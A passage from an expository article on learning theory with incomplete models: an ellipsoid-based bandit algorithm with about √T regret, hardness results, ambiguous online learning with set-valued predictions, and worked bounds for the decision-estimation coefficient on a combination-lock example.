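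The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it already counts as possible. It scores each arm by its lowest reward over all outcomes, after adding a penalty λ·q to the reward, where q grows with the outcome's distance from the centre of the ellipsoid. The agent plays the arm with the highest score until n·q reaches 1 for the average outcome of n plays, and then enlarges the ellipsoid. This takes only a few plays when the average outcome is far from the centre, but can take thousands when it is close.

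Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so there are only about ln T blocks. Each block adds at most about λ to the regret, and each round adds about another 1/λ. The total, λ·ln T + T/λ, grows like √T up to logarithmic factors if λ is about √T. An earlier version with blocks of fixed length had regret of order T^(2/3). According to the paper's disclosure, the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the authors' notes.

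Kosoy and Pathak state their regret bound with explicit constants. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the outcome, and σ = 1, the bound falls below T, the largest possible regret over T rounds, only after about 43 billion rounds. A guarantee can therefore be too weak to use even if the algorithm runs quickly.

Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of three quantities (hypothesis, arm and outcome). The simplex matters most in practice because it represents any finite list of possible outcomes, such as the doctor's combinations of symptoms. In all three cases, even planning, which means finding the best arm for a known hypothesis, is hard. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy, as Kosoy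 and Pathak show by constructing such a class.

### Predicting sets of possible labels

The same kind of partial knowledge can also help with prediction, where there are no actions or rewards. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to every situation. For instance, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now, but the driver chooses among the remaining positions. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes.

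Kosoy proves that, for every class with a finite set of labels, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in N predictions either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. In ordinary prediction with a true hypothesis in the class, only the first and last rates occur.

The √N rate arises because the learner doesn't find out about all its mistakes. Suppose there are infinitely many lamps. One is always on, and each of the others can be on or off whenever the learner looks. For each lamp it is shown, the learner can predict "on" or "on or off". Predicting "on" is a mistake if the lamp turns out to be off. Predicting "on or off" is a mistake if the lamp is the one that is always on, but the learner can't tell from seeing it on, because any other lamp could be on too.

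Over 10,000 predictions, an opponent can force 100 mistakes from any learner that doesn't randomise. The opponent shows the same lamp, switched on, up to 100 times. If the learner predicts "on or off" every time, this could be the special lamp, in which case the learner has made 100 mistakes. If the learner ever predicts "on", the opponent switches the lamp off, so the learner makes one mistake, and the opponent goes on to the next lamp. After 100 lamps, the learner has made 100 mistakes.

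A cautious learner can keep its mistakes to at most 200. For each lamp, it predicts "on or off" until it has seen that lamp on 100 times and never off, then predicts "on" until the lamp is off once. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the special lamp. Fewer than 100 other lamps appear more than 100 times, and it makes at most one mistake on each of them.

With a thousand lamps instead of infinitely many, the learner's mistakes have a fixed limit, but the opponent can force 999 in a long enough run. With an ordinary class of a thousand hypotheses, the opponent can force at most nine. Kosoy defines an ambiguous Littlestone dimension that gives the exact limit whenever it is finite. She also points out that no learner can be sure of identifying the true set of labels, because some possible labels may never occur. These results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and is never violated,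 even by rare errors.

### Applying the test to a new class

To apply Appel and Kosoy's test, a theorist must divide the problem into rounds, and each hypothesis must assign a credal set to every decision the agent can make in a round. If the environment has states, a round can be an episode and a decision can be a policy for that episode. The states can be hidden, since the outcome only has to include what the agent sees. But if a robot can break in one episode and stay broken, its credal sets must include the results of being broken from the start. The benchmark then falls to what a broken robot can guarantee, so V(M) is worth computing for a few typical models before trying to prove anything.

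The next step is to bound the estimation term β, by counting the models or finding the dimension of the class. The last and usually hardest step is to bound dec(ε). An upper bound requires a good choice of p for every possible reference model. To show that a class is hard, it is enough to find one reference model that many models in the class resemble, each with a different best decision.

The combination lock with twenty steps and two actions, which has 1,048,576 possible codes, is a useful test case. Suppose that under model i, the i-th code pays 1 with probability at least 0.6, and the payoffs of the other codes are left unspecified. The benchmark is then 0.6. With δ = 0.001, β is only about 21, so estimation is easy. To bound the coefficient from below, take the reference model under which every code pays 1 with probability ½. Whatever p the agent chooses, there is some code that it tries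 with probability at most one in 1,048,576. The model for that code differs from the reference only when the agent tries the code, so the average squared distance is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The coefficient therefore stays at 0.1 or more until ε² falls below that number, which takes about 4.4 billion episodes. Until then, the bound for E2D allows an average regret of 0.2 or more.

Yet the class is learnable by Appel and Kosoy's definition, because an ordinary bandit algorithm can treat each code as an arm and achieve regret that grows like √T. A class with a finite list of decisions is always learnable by this definition, so a theorist has to look at the size of the coefficient at realistic values of ε as well as its rate.

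The coefficient also reflects how much a sensor helps. Suppose a lamp lights after the first step with probability at least 0.8 if the step was right and at most 0.2 if it was wrong, and the later steps have similar lamps. A reference model under which the lamps light half the time now differs from every model in the class, whichever code the agent tries. The average squared distance is at least 0.05, about ten million times as large as before, and the coefficient for this reference is only about 2ε². A learning theorem for incomplete models with hidden states could use a condition of this kind, but proving it would require finding a good p for every other reference model.
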